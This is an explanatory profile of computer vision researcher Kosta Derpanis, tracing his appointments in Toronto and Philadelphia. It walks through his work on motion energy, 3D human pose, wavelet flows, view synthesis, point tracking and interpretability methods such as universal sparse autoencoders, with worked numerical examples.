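# Konstantinos (Kosta) Derpanis: career, research and students

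## What posts has Derpanis held, from York student to York professor?

Konstantinos (Kosta) Derpanis is a Canadian computer scientist and an associate professor at York University in Toronto. He works on computer vision, the study of how machines extract information from images and video. His early research dealt with how a program can describe what is moving in a video and in which direction. He later worked on methods for recovering the pose of a human body from ordinary photographs and for generating images. In recent years he has also studied what vision systems have learned internally.

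That last subject, interpretability, is research into what a neural network has learned and how it reaches its outputs. Most current vision systems are neural networks, models that consist of layers of simple numerical units. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer before it by a connection strength, adds up the results and passes a new number on. A training procedure adjusts the connection strengths, example after example, until the outputs are right often enough. The numbers that the units produce for a given input are the network's activations, so photographs of a dog and a bus give different activations. A large network can produce millions of activations for a single picture, and one on its own usually means little to a person. A good part of interpretability research consists of finding order in them.

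Derpanis has spent almost all of his career in Toronto. He studied at two universities there and has taught at two, and his outside affiliations are also with Toronto laboratories. The exception is a stay in Philadelphia in the early 2010s.

### Degrees and supervisors

Derpanis earned an honours BSc in computer science at the University of Toronto in 2000, then an MSc in 2003 and a PhD in 2010 at York. The dates come from YFile (2021), York's news service, which introduced him when he returned as a professor. York computer scientists John Tsotsos and Richard Wildes co-supervised his master's degree, and Wildes supervised his doctorate.

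Derpanis (2006), *Characterizing Image Motion*, his report for the doctoral qualifying examination, lists both Wildes and Tsotsos as supervisors, with Minas Spetsakis and Hugh R. Wilson as committee members. Tsotsos was therefore still formally involved in June 2006, well after the master's degree. Either he stepped back during the following four years or the later biographies left him out for simplicity. Derpanis, who is in a good position to know, names Wildes alone as his PhD supervisor on his homepage.

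The thesis is titled *On the Role of Representation in the Analysis of Visual Spacetime*. "Visual spacetime" is video treated as a solid block, with two dimensions for the picture and one for time. In those years the group measured which way the patterns in that block slant at each point, as in York University's *Early Spatiotemporal Grouping with a Distributed Oriented Energy Representation*.

York also credits him with an honourable mention for a national dissertation prize. The Canadian Image Processing and Pattern Recognition Society (CIPPRS), which awards the prize and runs the annual Conference on Computer and Robot Vision, confirms this on a page headed *Lifetime Achievement Awards*. Alex Levinshtein of the University of Toronto won the 2010 Doctoral Dissertation Award, and Derpanis (his first name is misspelled on the page) received the honourable mention. The society named one winner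 and one honourable mention each year from 2010 to 2016, so the distinction amounts to second place. Under the current rules, the award covers robotics, medical imaging and pattern recognition as well as computer vision, and the thesis must come from a Canadian institution. In 2020 CIPPRS renamed the award after John Barron, a computer vision researcher who had been a doctoral student of Tsotsos.

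Mikhail Sizintsev and He Zhao, both from Wildes's laboratory, won that prize outright, Sizintsev in 2012 and Zhao for 2022. The laboratory, where Sizintsev did his PhD, works on computer vision with a strong focus on video.

The same laboratory's people page at York University says that Derpanis completed his MSc and PhD and "worked as Research Associate". The page gives no dates for the job, and the biographies published by York and Derpanis do not mention it. It was probably not a separate stage of his career, since the page says the same of all thirteen alumni who took a degree in the group, which suggests a routine appointment during graduate study or in the months around it. However, he could have held the post in the seven years between his two York degrees, or in the gap of up to two years between his PhD and his first faculty job.

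### Philadelphia

After his PhD, Derpanis became a postdoctoral researcher in the General Robotics, Automation, Sensing and Perception (GRASP) Laboratory, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for robotics research. Computer vision is part of the field because robots have to work out from their cameras where things are and how they are moving. His supervisor was Kostas Daniilidis, according to an announcement from York's Lassonde School of Engineering.

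GRASP Lab's alumni page, *Kosta Derpanis*, lists him as a postdoc in computer and information science and marks the entry "'12", presumably for the year he left. No source gives a start date, but he received his doctorate in 2010 and had a faculty job from 2012, so he can't have spent much more than two years there.

Derpanis's connection with the laboratory outlasted his job there. The laboratory lists five papers under his name, four about recovering the pose or motion of the human body. One of those four appeared at a conference in 2017, five years after he left.

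### Ryerson, and a doubtful rank

In 2012 Derpanis joined the Department of Computer Science at Ryerson University in Toronto. Ryerson became Toronto Metropolitan University in 2022, after he had left. Older biographies of him use the name "Ryerson", while newer sources on the department may use the new name.

The year is fairly well supported, since YFile gives 2012 and the GRASP Lab's "'12" fits it. The rank is less certain. According to YFile, he joined "as an associate professor". The Lassonde School of Engineering has the same words, but it was republishing YFile's article, so it doesn't independently confirm the rank.

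There is reason to doubt that Derpanis joined Ryerson as an associate professor in 2012. North American universities normally hire people straight from a postdoc as assistant professors and promote them to associate professor, usually with tenure, some five or six years later. Direct appointment at the higher rank does happen, but it would be unusual for someone two years past the doctorate. York's 2021 account, which covers those nine years in one sentence, probably gives the rank he held when he left Ryerson. Ryerson Computer Science's *Potential Faculty Supervisors from the MSc and PhD Programs in Computer Science* (2014) doesn't settle the question, because it lists everybody as "Prof." regardless of rank. The earliest biography that clearly describes him as an associate professor at Ryerson dates from about 2018, when an ordinary promotion would have come through. His rank between 2012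 and then remains uncertain.

For the 2014 list, Derpanis summed up his research programme with the question "How do we represent the visual dynamic world?", which is roughly the subject of his thesis. He supervised graduate students and also helped teach beginners. According to Ryerson Computer Science's *Computer Science News & Announcements*, he coordinated a free five-day "Code Camp" for incoming students in August 2015. The department had noticed that newcomers with no programming experience struggled to learn the basic ideas and the punctuation of a language like Java at the same time, so the camp taught the ideas first, using a visual tool from MIT in which students build phone apps.

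NEXT Canada, a non-profit organisation that trains entrepreneurs, published the biography *Kosta Derpanis* in about 2018. By then he was also an adjunct professor at York and a faculty affiliate of Vision: Science to Applications (VISTA), a York research programme that connects the study of biological and machine vision with practical uses. An adjunct post is a secondary appointment for someone whose main job is elsewhere, and universities often use it so that an outsider can supervise their graduate students. NEXT Canada does not explain what his post involved or when it began, but it gave him a formal tie to York well before York hired him.

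### What a Vector faculty affiliate is

Derpanis has been a faculty affiliate of the Vector Institute, a non-profit AI research institute in Toronto, since September 2018, when it selected 63 affiliates from nine institutions across Ontario. Ryerson Computer Science reported at the time that he and his colleague Neil Bruce were the only two from Ryerson. Vector carries out research, helps to train people for AI jobs, and works with companies, hospitals and governments.

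A faculty affiliate of the Vector Institute is a university professor who belongs to its Faculty Affiliates Program but works for another employer. The form researchers fill in for access to Vector's building defines the role only as membership of that program, but its entries for other roles make the distinction clearer. A research intern signs a contractor agreement with Vector's human resources office. A postdoc works under one of Vector's own faculty members, has a contract with the institute, or both. The entry for affiliates mentions no contract. Vector also has a separate category for students and postdocs supervised by an affiliate, so a member of Derpanis's group would not register on the form as a Vector graduate student.

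Derpanis kept his Vector Institute affiliation when he moved from Ryerson to York, and the institute's page about him now lists him as an associate professor at York. Calling him "Derpanis of the Vector Institute" is therefore loosely accurate but misleading about who employs him.

### Back to York

York hired Derpanis in 2021. YFile announced that September that he was joining the Lassonde School of Engineering in the fall as an associate professor in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, the successor to the department where he had been a student. Without the announcement, his move could be dated only to the period of about four years between the NEXT Canada biography, which gives his job at Ryerson, and the 2022 version of his homepage, which places him at York.

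Derpanis already knew some of his colleagues when he returned to York. The university's Centre for Vision Research includes computer scientists, psychologists, biologists and a few philosophers who study vision. Its staff list, York University's *York Faculty*, includes Derpanis, Tsotsos, who co-supervised his master's degree, and Wilson, now emeritus, who sat on his committee in 2006.

In mid-2026 Derpanis still introduced himself as an associate professor at York and a Vector faculty affiliate, according to *#KostasThoughts*, an archive of his public remarks. He had also become a member of ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers. Like his Vector role, this is an affiliation, not a job. His interests had changed too. In 2021 York introduced him as a specialist in motion analysis and human motion understanding. Five years later he listed his interests as computer vision,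 deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), generative AI and interpretability.

### The Samsung post

Derpanis has held a position at the Samsung AI Centre Toronto, a corporate research laboratory whose main subjects include computer vision. The type and length of that position are harder to establish than anything else in his career.

Derpanis described himself as a visiting professor at the Samsung centre on the 2022 version of his homepage. On Bluesky, which he joined in November 2024, he described himself as an associate professor at York and a computer vision scientist at Samsung AI. The two Samsung roles could be different jobs, but more probably they are one job, with its formal title on the homepage and an informal description in the short Bluesky profile. Marcus Brubaker, a York colleague in the same field, also called himself a visiting professor at the Samsung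 centre on his page *About Me* while holding a full faculty post. The title therefore seems to be one that Samsung gave to professors who worked with the laboratory and kept their university jobs. Neither Derpanis nor York has said how much of his time the arrangement took, or whether Samsung paid him or York for it.

He had the Samsung post by 2022. York did not mention Samsung when it introduced him in 2021, but this is weak evidence that he started later, because York also left out his Vector affiliation, which he had held for three years. His Bluesky profile still named Samsung in November 2025, but he had evidently not updated it for a while, since it also still advertised his role at a conference held that June. The profile shows only that he considered himself a Samsung scientist at some point after November 2024.

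Derpanis's mid-2026 introduction does not mention Samsung, which may mean that his position there has ended. The omission alone would be weak evidence, since he may simply have trimmed the text, but he also seems to have replaced Samsung with another affiliation. In 2022 he wrote that he was "also" a Vector affiliate and a visiting professor at Samsung. The 2026 sentence is nearly identical, but lists his ELLIS membership in place of the Samsung position. He may have made the change only to feature the newer affiliation, and neither he nor Samsung has announced a departure.

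## What has he contributed on motion, human pose and image generation?

Much of Derpanis's work on motion, human pose and image generation allows for several possible answers when an image is ambiguous, though he may never have planned this common approach. His doctoral method could record two motions at the same spot in a video. The pose method from his Penn collaboration gave a likelihood for each possible joint location, and a tracking method from 2025 produces many possible paths for a single moving point.

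He was first author on the main papers from his doctorate. He is a middle author on the later ones, and in computer vision the first author usually does most of the hands-on work, so those results are only partly his.

### Motion as slant

Derpanis's thesis dealt with video as a solid block of stacked frames, in which anything visible leaves a trail. A parked car's trail runs straight through the block because the car covers the same pixels in every frame. If the car drives to the right, its trail leans right, and the faster it drives, the more the trail leans.

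Optical flow, a common way of measuring motion at the time, assigns one velocity to each pixel. This fails when someone walks behind a chain-link fence, because the fence and the person share the same patch of the picture, and it works poorly for fire or smoke. Derpanis and his supervisor Wildes instead measured how strongly the pattern in a video was oriented in each of many directions across space and time. Their 2010 paper, *Dynamic Texture Recognition Based on Distributions of Spacetime Oriented Structure*, applied this to "dynamic textures" such as flames, water and windblown leaves, which have no single object to follow.

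The method starts by passing a set of small three-dimensional filters over the clip. Each filter responds strongly where the pattern has a particular slant. The responses swing between positive and negative as light and dark patches pass, so the program squares them to keep them from canceling out when it adds them up over the whole clip. Each filter's sum is the clip's "energy" in that direction.

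A single filter also responds to how the texture looks in a still frame, such as whether its stripes are vertical or horizontal. The program therefore adds the energies of four filters for each motion, chosen so that the total depends on the motion and hardly at all on the stripes. It then divides each total by the sum of all the totals plus a small constant that keeps the division stable for nearly blank clips. This removes the effect of contrast and produces a histogram of 27 shares, which cover no motion, three speeds in each of eight directions, and two kinds of flicker.

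This small example uses invented numbers and three filter directions, and it leaves out the four-filter sum and the constant. Traffic moves mostly right in clip A and mostly left in clip B.

| Filter direction | Clip A: responses at four points | Clip A: squared and added | Clip A: share | Clip B: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightward | 4, −4, 4, −4 | 64 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Leftward | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
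| Static | 4, −4, 0, 0 | 32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

If clip A had twice the contrast, every response would double and every energy would quadruple. The total would rise from 100 to 400, but each energy's share of it would stay the same.

To compare two clips, the program multiplies their shares in each direction, takes the square root of each product and adds the results. This sum is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, one of several measures the two researchers tried. Clips A and B score √(0.64 × 0.04) + √(0.04 × 0.64) + √(0.32 × 0.32) = 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.32 = 0.64. Scores range from 0 for histograms with no overlap to 1 for identical ones. The program gives a new clip the label of the most similar clip in the database.

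Earlier methods had reached about 90% accuracy on the standard set of 50 scenes, but mostly when the training and test clips came from exactly the same viewpoint. When the views didn't overlap, accuracy fell to about 20%, which suggests that these methods relied more on a scene's appearance than on its motion. Derpanis and Wildes regrouped the clips into seven kinds, such as smoke, waterfalls and windblown vegetation, and classified over 90% correctly from motion alone. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 20%, because seven kinds are easier to tell apart than 50 scenes, but it is still good evidence that the histograms capture something general about how water or smoke moves.

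In *Action Spotting and Recognition Based on a Spatiotemporal Orientation Analysis* (2013), Derpanis, Sizintsev and colleagues used the same measurements to find an action in a long video from one short example. They kept a separate histogram for each point of the example, then slid the example through the video to find where the histograms matched. A direct search of 200 small frames took 26 minutes. Comparing the histograms with the Bhattacharyya coefficient let them use the Fourier transform to speed up the search, which then took 20 seconds, including 16 for filtering.

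The method found every walk and wave in two cluttered outdoor scenes, one with dappled sunlight and one with a chain-link fence, and raised no false alarms, though two scenes are too few to prove much. On a larger public test set, it generally beat earlier methods that also worked from one example, but it tended to confuse one-handed waves with two-handed ones. It also assumed a stationary camera, and its rigid template worked poorly when body shape or speed differed greatly.

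The most interesting result in that paper may be a control experiment on sports videos. When Derpanis and colleagues removed the athlete from the input, leaving only the background, a popular type of classifier did about as well as before. High scores on such videos could therefore come from recognising the swimming pool rather than the dive. Derpanis returned to this concern in a 2022 study of static and dynamic information in video networks.

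In *A Spatiotemporal Oriented Energy Network for Dynamic Texture Recognition*, Hadji and Wildes (2017), from the same laboratory, stacked the filters in several layers and achieved the best results at the time on dynamic textures. In video recognition generally, however, neural networks that learn their own filters from large collections of video have replaced hand-designed filters.

### Body pose in a grid of cells

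The main work from the Penn collaboration was on locating a person's joints in 3D from a single ordinary photograph. A photograph doesn't record depth, so a forearm pointing towards the camera can look much like one pointing away.

Most neural networks for estimating 3D human pose from a single image gave three coordinates for each joint. When two positions are equally plausible, a network trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the point halfway between them, where the joint almost certainly isn't. In *Coarse-to-Fine Volumetric Prediction for Single-Image 3D Human Pose*, Pavlakos, Zhou and colleagues (2016) divided the space around the person into 64 × 64 × 64 cells and trained a network to give the likelihood of each joint being in each cell. The training target was a soft blob centred on the joint's true position. To locate a joint, the program picks the cell with the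 highest value.

The grid lets the network assign likelihood to two possible locations at once, and each cell provides its own feedback during training. The team tested the idea on Human3.6M, a collection of videos of people performing everyday actions, with known joint positions. A network that predicted coordinates had an average error of 112.41 mm per joint, compared with 85.82 mm for an otherwise very similar network that predicted cells.

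The drawback is that, with 16 joints, the network has to fill in more than four million cells. The team wanted to chain several network modules together so that each could improve on the last, but stacking them at full resolution brought diminishing returns. They refined only the depth dimension in stages, because a photograph doesn't show depth. The first module used a single layer of depth, which amounts to finding the joints in the flat picture. The next two used two and four layers, and the last used all 64. This left the hardest predictions until the network had processed most of the evidence.

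Four modules arranged in stages had an error of 64.76 mm, compared with 75.06 mm for four modules that all worked at full depth. Even two staged modules, with an error of 69.77 mm, did better than the four unstaged ones.

In the comparison with other research groups, the final error was 71.90 mm, compared with 107.26 mm for the best earlier method. This was higher than the 64.76 mm in the internal tests, probably because those tests supplied the true distance from the camera to the pelvis, while here the team had to estimate it from an average skeleton. Reducing the error by a third on a standard benchmark was a large step in 2017, when the paper appeared at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

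The method needed training photographs with known 3D joint positions, which are rare outside laboratories. For everyday pictures, Pavlakos and colleagues used two networks, one that located the joints in the image and another that estimated their 3D positions from those locations. This version was less accurate in a direct comparison (an error of 78.10 mm against 69.77 mm), because the second network didn't have the photograph as input and couldn't correct the first one's mistakes. Later methods have largely dropped the full grid, which uses a lot of memory, and many now recover the body's whole surface instead of just its joints.

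### Faster training for image generators

The main idea of *Wavelet Flow* (Yu, Derpanis and Brubaker, 2020) is also to work from coarse to fine. (The byline gives Derpanis a Samsung affiliation, so he had that post by 2020.) The paper is about normalizing flows, which are image generators built entirely from reversible steps. The steps turn an image into random noise, and reversing them turns noise into an image. Because no information is lost, a flow can also calculate the exact probability it assigns to a given image, which many other generators can't do. But reversibility forces the model to carry every pixel value through the calculation, and training a good one could take months of graphics processor (GPU) time.

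Wavelet Flow first replaces the four values in each 2 × 2 block of pixels with an average and three differences: left against right, top against bottom, and one diagonal against the other. The averages form a copy of the image at half the width and height, and the differences hold exactly the information needed to restore the original. Ten rounds, each applied to the averages from the previous one, reduce a 1024 × 1024 image to a single pixel.

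One small flow then learns which single pixels are likely, and ten others each learn which details are likely given the smaller image. If I₀ is the single pixel, Iᵢ the image after i doublings and Dᵢ the details that enlarge it once more, the probability of the full image is

p(Iₙ) = p(I₀) × p(D₀ | I₀) × p(D₁ | I₁) × … × p(Dₙ₋₁ | Iₙ₋₁).

Training maximises the logarithm of this product, which is a sum with one term for each flow. The flows can therefore train separately, on different machines, without exchanging information.

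Training on faces at 256 × 256 pixels took about 430 GPU hours, while Glow, the leading normalizing flow at the time, needed roughly 6,700. The "15 times faster" claim comes from this comparison, but the Glow figure is an estimate from its training logs, and training was only about six times faster on pictures of bedrooms. The complete model for 1024 × 1024 faces took 672 GPU hours to train. No one had trained a normalizing flow at that size before, although generative adversarial networks, another type of image generator, could already produce faces that large.

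Wavelet Flow's images were worse than Glow's. On bedrooms, it had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, of 121.20, while Glow had 60.03 (lower is better). Faces sometimes had eyes of different colours, a fault that appeared only at the finer scales, and Yu and colleagues could not determine the cause. The best-looking samples took about half an hour to produce for a 256 × 256 face and more than 35 hours for a 1024 × 1024 one, so the saving was only in training. Diffusion models have since overtaken flows of this kind for making images, and by 2023 Yu, Brubaker and Derpanis were using them too.

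### New views of a scene

Novel view synthesis means generating an image of a scene from a camera position that was never photographed. In *Long-Term Photometric Consistent Novel View Synthesis with Diffusion Models*, Yu, Forghani and colleagues (2023) studied a hard version in which the program gets one photograph and a camera path. After a few steps along the path, most of what the camera would see lies outside the photograph, so the program has to invent it.

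A diffusion model starts with random noise and gradually removes it until an image remains. Here the model generates views of a room one at a time, and for each it also receives the previous view and the camera's movement since then. A new run produces a different but equally plausible room.

The usual scores for image generators can't tell whether successive views show the same room. A program could ignore the requested camera position completely and still get an excellent FID. The team therefore proposed a new measure, the thresholded symmetric epipolar distance (TSED). Suppose that a tap is visible in one view. Without knowing how far away it is, nobody can say exactly where it should be in the next view, but the camera's movement alone determines a line on which it must lie. The measure uses this as follows:

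1. A standard program finds matching details in two neighbouring views.
2. For each match, TSED takes the distance between the detail and its line in both images, and averages the two.
3. The pair counts as consistent if it has at least ten matches and the median distance is below a chosen threshold. The median keeps a few false matches from spoiling the result.
4. The score is the percentage of neighbouring pairs that pass.

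TSED needs no 3D model of the scene, so it works on generated images of rooms that don't exist. It can't detect when a detail is in the wrong position along the correct epipolar line.

On videos of property tours, the model scored higher on TSED than two earlier systems, GeoGPT and LookOut. TSED was useful because FID didn't show the difference between the new model and GeoGPT. At the end of a 20-image sequence, their FID scores were almost the same (41.95 for the new model and 41.87 for GeoGPT), but neighbouring images from the new model had on average 94 matching details, against 33 for GeoGPT. In one example, the cabinet under a sink changed from frame to frame in both older systems. However, the team designed the test as well as the model, and they retrained LookOut themselves because its trained version for these videos wasn't available. On unusual camera paths, the new model stayed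 more consistent than GeoGPT but lost picture quality faster. Large video generators that follow a given camera path have since taken over much of this task.

A related project, *SPIn-NeRF* (Mirzaei, Aumentado-Armstrong and colleagues, 2023), removes unwanted objects from neural radiance fields, networks that store a 3D scene so that it can be rendered from any side. The user roughly marks the object in one photograph. The method locates the object in the 3D scene, then uses tools for retouching 2D images to help fill the hole, while keeping the filling consistent from every angle. The team also published photographs of real scenes with and without the object, so that other researchers could compare their results with the real scene. Many researchers now use Gaussian splatting instead, which stores a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs and renders much faster.

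### Tracking points that disappear

In 2025 Derpanis returned to motion with work on point tracking, in which a program follows one spot, such as a button on a coat, through a video. Tracking becomes difficult when the spot goes out of sight. The best trackers predict only one path, so if the coat could reappear on either side of a pillar, they may predict a path partway between the two possibilities.

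*Generative Point Tracking with Flow Matching* (Tesfaldet, Harley and colleagues, 2025) presents a tracker that generates many possible paths for a point in a video. It starts with random guesses around the point's last known position. A network compares the image near each guess with the original spot and estimates the true path, and the tracker moves the guess part of the way towards it. After several rounds, the tracker moves on to the next, overlapping stretch of video. Different random guesses lead to different paths, which spread out while the point is hidden and converge when it reappears, if it looks distinctive.

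Unlike some test collections, the widely used TAP-Vid does not record where points are while they are hidden, so the team slid a black bar, 100 pixels wide, across its videos to cover points whose positions were already known. Their tracker scored 63.7 on hidden points, compared with 54.2 for CoTracker3, a leading single-path tracker that they had trained in the same way. The score averages the percentages of points that land within several fixed distances of the truth. On visible points the lead was small, 74.7 to 73.0. The new tracker is less than half the size of CoTracker3 and runs twice as fast. However, a version of CoTracker3 with extra training on 15,000 real videos was ahead on visible points in the ordinary benchmark, 77.3 to 75.9.

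Tesfaldet and colleagues drew ten paths for each stretch of video and chose among them using the tracker's own confidence estimates, but the score on hidden points rose only to 65.6. Choosing the path closest to the truth, which is possible only in a test, would have given 71.3. The tracker often generates a better path than the one it selects, and the team expects most further gains to come from better confidence estimates.

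## How does his research explain what vision networks have learned?

Derpanis's 2013 control experiment on sports videos could only compare a classifier's scores, but his later work also examines neural networks' activations. He first studied single properties that the researchers chose in advance, then worked on methods that find concepts nobody has listed, and later compared the concepts of several networks.

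Derpanis is the last author of three of the four main papers, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher. Matthew Kowal is the first author of three of the four and a co-author of the other.

### Appearance or motion

In *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) call information static if it is visible in a single frame, like colour or texture, and dynamic if it takes several frames to see, like movement or flicker. To separate the two, they made pairs of videos that shared one kind of information and differed in the other. For pairs that shared dynamic information, they repainted one video in two artistic styles, which changes the colours and textures but keeps the movement. For pairs that shared static information, they kept the style and shuffled the frames, so that each frame looked normal but the movement made no sense.

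They then ran both videos of each pair through a trained network and compared the activations of its channels, which are groups of units that respond to the same pattern anywhere in the picture. A channel encodes appearance if its activations for the two videos rise and fall together over many static pairs, and movement if they do so over dynamic pairs. Some channels encode both.

SlowOnly, a standard network trained on a large collection of human actions called Kinetics-400, came out as 38.4% static and 21.4% dynamic. The formula behind these percentages converts average correlations into shares, including one for a control pair of identical videos, so they aren't literal counts of channels. Calculating backwards from the percentages shows that shuffling the frames, which changed only the movement, made little difference to the network's activations, which still correlated at about 0.95.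 When only the appearance changed, the correlation was about 0.37.

Most of the models were biased towards static information, both in recognising actions and in outlining moving objects. The main exceptions had two streams, one of which specialised in motion or in rapidly sampled frames and passed information to the other.

The training videos mattered too. Diving48 contains dives that differ only by a rotation or a flip, and it was made to test whether networks can recognize movement. But networks trained on it were not much more dynamic than those trained on Kinetics. When the team retrained networks on shuffled frames, the networks kept much of their accuracy on Diving48 but lost more on Something-Something-v2, which shows people handling objects. This test doesn't depend on the correlation formula, so it is good evidence that a high score on Diving48 doesn't require much ability to recognize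 movement.

*Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022) is an extended version of the study. According to the abstract in the laboratory's *Publications* list, the bias of most models stabilizes during the first half of training. The abstract also describes StaticDropout, a training technique that pushes action recognition networks towards dynamic information.

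A method like this can only find what researchers look for. Some channels in networks trained on Diving48 fitted neither category, and the researchers couldn't identify what those channels responded to.

### Concepts without a list

Two papers at CVPR 2024 did not use the predefined categories. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) maps the concepts that a network uses to recognise one class of object, such as tow trucks, and the links between concepts in different layers. The program takes 50 pictures of the class, divides each into regions with similar activations, and groups similar regions from different pictures. One group might contain wheels and another asphalt.

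To weigh the link between "wheel" in one layer and "wheel on the road" in a later one, the program calculates how nudging the earlier activations towards "wheel" would change the later activations. The weight is the share of examples in which they would move closer to "wheel on the road".

In three networks that the team mapped at every layer, the number of concepts peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through, then fell to about two in the final layer, typically the object and its background. The background therefore still contributes to the final decision, which fits the earlier results on sports videos. A map can also help explain a single mistake. When one network misclassified a tricycle as a rickshaw, the wheels and handlebars matched its tricycle concepts, but the collapsible hood and the background matched its rickshaw concepts.

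In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to video. Their method, Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD), groups tubes, each of which might follow a hand through ten frames, instead of flat regions. They studied transformers, which process information in many parallel units called attention heads. Removing one concept usually changes little because other heads carry similar information, so the team removed large random sets of concepts thousands of times and ranked each concept by how much performance dropped in the runs that left it out.

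They compared four video models trained in different ways, including one for tracking hidden objects and one for matching video with text. Among the models' most important concepts, they found 40 sets of four, one from each model, that picked out overlapping parts of the same videos. One set followed a moving object. The overlap averaged 17.1%, compared with 0.6% for all possible sets, but this is mostly because the search only accepted overlaps above 15%. The existence of 40 such sets is better evidence that the models share concepts, though the team looked at only two types of action. Finding matches after the fact also takes a great deal of computation as the number of models grows.

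### A shared dictionary

In 2025 Derpanis and colleagues made the comparison part of the training, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Single units are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. An SAE represents a network's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, where each entry ideally corresponds to one concept. Its encoder turns the activations into a code, which is a list of concept strengths that are mostly zero, and the dictionary turns the code back into approximate activations.

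Two separately trained SAEs are hard to compare, since entry 12 might stand for fur in one and sky in the other. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore trained one system on several networks at once, so that entry 12 would mean the same thing in all of them. In a universal sparse autoencoder (USAE), each network has its own encoder and dictionary, but they all use the same code. The encoder for network i is

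Z = TopK(W⁽ⁱ⁾(A⁽ⁱ⁾ − b⁽ⁱ⁾)).

Here A⁽ⁱ⁾ stands for the network's activations and b⁽ⁱ⁾ for a learned offset. The learned weights W⁽ⁱ⁾ give every concept a score, and TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The result, Z, is the shared code. Multiplying it by the dictionary D⁽ʲ⁾ of any network j gives an estimate of that network's activations:

Â⁽ʲ⁾ = Z D⁽ʲ⁾.

The training loss adds up the errors for all M networks:

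L = ‖A⁽¹⁾ − Â⁽¹⁾‖ + ‖A⁽²⁾ − Â⁽²⁾‖ + … + ‖A⁽ᴹ⁾ − Â⁽ᴹ⁾‖.

Each training step encodes only one network, chosen at random, but reconstructs all of them. In an invented example with two networks, A and B, three concepts and K = 1, both networks have processed the same image patch, and A is chosen. Its encoder gives the three concepts scores of 2, 0.4 and 0.1. Because K = 1, only the highest score is kept, so the code is (2, 0, 0).

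| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual activations | (4, 2) | (5, 4, 6) |
| Dictionary entry for concept 1 | (2, 0.5) | (1, 0, 3) |
| Reconstruction (entry × 2) | (4, 1) | (2, 0, 6) |
| Size of the error | 1 | 5 |

The loss is 1 + 5 = 6. The program now adjusts A's encoder and dictionary to reduce it. B's dictionary doesn't change in this step, so B's error can fall only if A's encoder produces a code that also suits B. When the random choice falls on B, B's encoder has to produce a code that also suits A. Over many steps, this favours concepts that help to reconstruct both networks.

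Thasarathan and colleagues used three image networks. DinoV2 learned without labels, partly by matching different views of the same picture. SigLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and a vision transformer (ViT) learned from the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The team took activations from each network's final layer for the ImageNet training pictures. The dictionaries had 6,144 entries, and training them took about three days on one graphics processor.

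### What the three networks had in common

The dictionaries captured 77% of the variation in DinoV2's activations, 61% in SigLIP's and 59% in ViT's. Separate SAEs captured about 80%, 70% and 70%, so sharing a code reduces accuracy somewhat. Many of the entries were easy to recognise, such as the colour yellow, bolts, dog faces and the open jaws of animals.

A concept "fires" when its strength passes a threshold. Over 1,000 of the concepts fired about equally often in all three networks. This is limited evidence that the networks share those concepts, because a concept could fire on completely different pictures in each network.

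The team also counted how often a concept fired in all three networks on the same patch. Among the 1,000 most important concepts, about 27% of DinoV2's firings were shared in this way, compared with 34% for SigLIP and 33% for ViT. Among the top hundred or so, more than half were shared. The networks seem to have a core set of concepts in common and to agree much less on the many others.

The number of shared firings correlated at 0.63 with a concept's importance, and at 0.89 among concepts with at least 1,000 shared firings. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal. But part of this correlation probably comes from how often a concept fires, which affects both measures. They measure importance as "energy", which is calculated by multiplying the concept's dictionary entry by its average strength and squaring the length of the result. If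 two concepts are equally strong when they fire, but one fires on ten times as many patches, its average strength is ten times higher and its energy a hundred times higher. It also has ten times as many chances to fire together with the other networks. The proportion of a concept's firings that are shared would have been a fairer test than the number.

A few concepts fired almost only in one network. DinoV2's included lines converging on a vanishing point, scenes at an angle, objects at different depths and the top faces of boxes. This makes sense because DinoV2 was trained to match different views of a picture. Some of SigLIP's combined objects with writing, such as one that responded to both star shapes and the word "star".

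The shared code also lets the team draw the same concept as each network represents it, a method they call coordinated activation maximization. The program creates one image per network and repeatedly changes its pixels to make the chosen concept fire as strongly as possible, with a penalty that keeps the image fairly natural. Because the concept has the same number in every network, the images can be compared directly. For simple patterns such as curves, DinoV2's images had much larger shapes than the other networks' images. For a concept the team had named "brown grass", some networks' images contained birds, so the name didn't cover everything the concept responded to.

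### Does training find shared concepts or create them?

The loss favors shared concepts. Each patch has room for only K concepts, and an entry that helps with all three networks reduces three terms of the sum rather than one. The method therefore finds many shared concepts partly because of its design.

The best check on this is a comparison with SAEs trained on one network alone, which gain nothing from finding shared concepts. Thasarathan and colleagues paired the entries of each USAE dictionary with those of an SAE trained only on the same network, and counted pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5 as matches (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated). They found matches for 38% of concepts in ViT, 26% in DinoV2 and 23% in SigLIP. Random dictionaries produced no matches. The 1,000 concepts with the most shared firings had higher average similarity: 0.65 in DinoV2, 0.52 in ViT and 0.40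 in SigLIP. This is fairly good evidence that the USAE training did not simply invent the shared concepts.

The unmatched majority is harder to interpret. The team suggests that universal training finds concepts that may not emerge in separate training. However, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, point out that many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well, and that small changes in training can produce a very different one. Even random dictionaries can do well on automatic interpretability scores. Thomas Fel co-authored both papers. Two ordinary SAEs trained on the same network might also disagree about most of their entries. Without a comparison between two such SAEs, the 26% figure could mean that universal training found many new concepts or that SAEs are unreliable.

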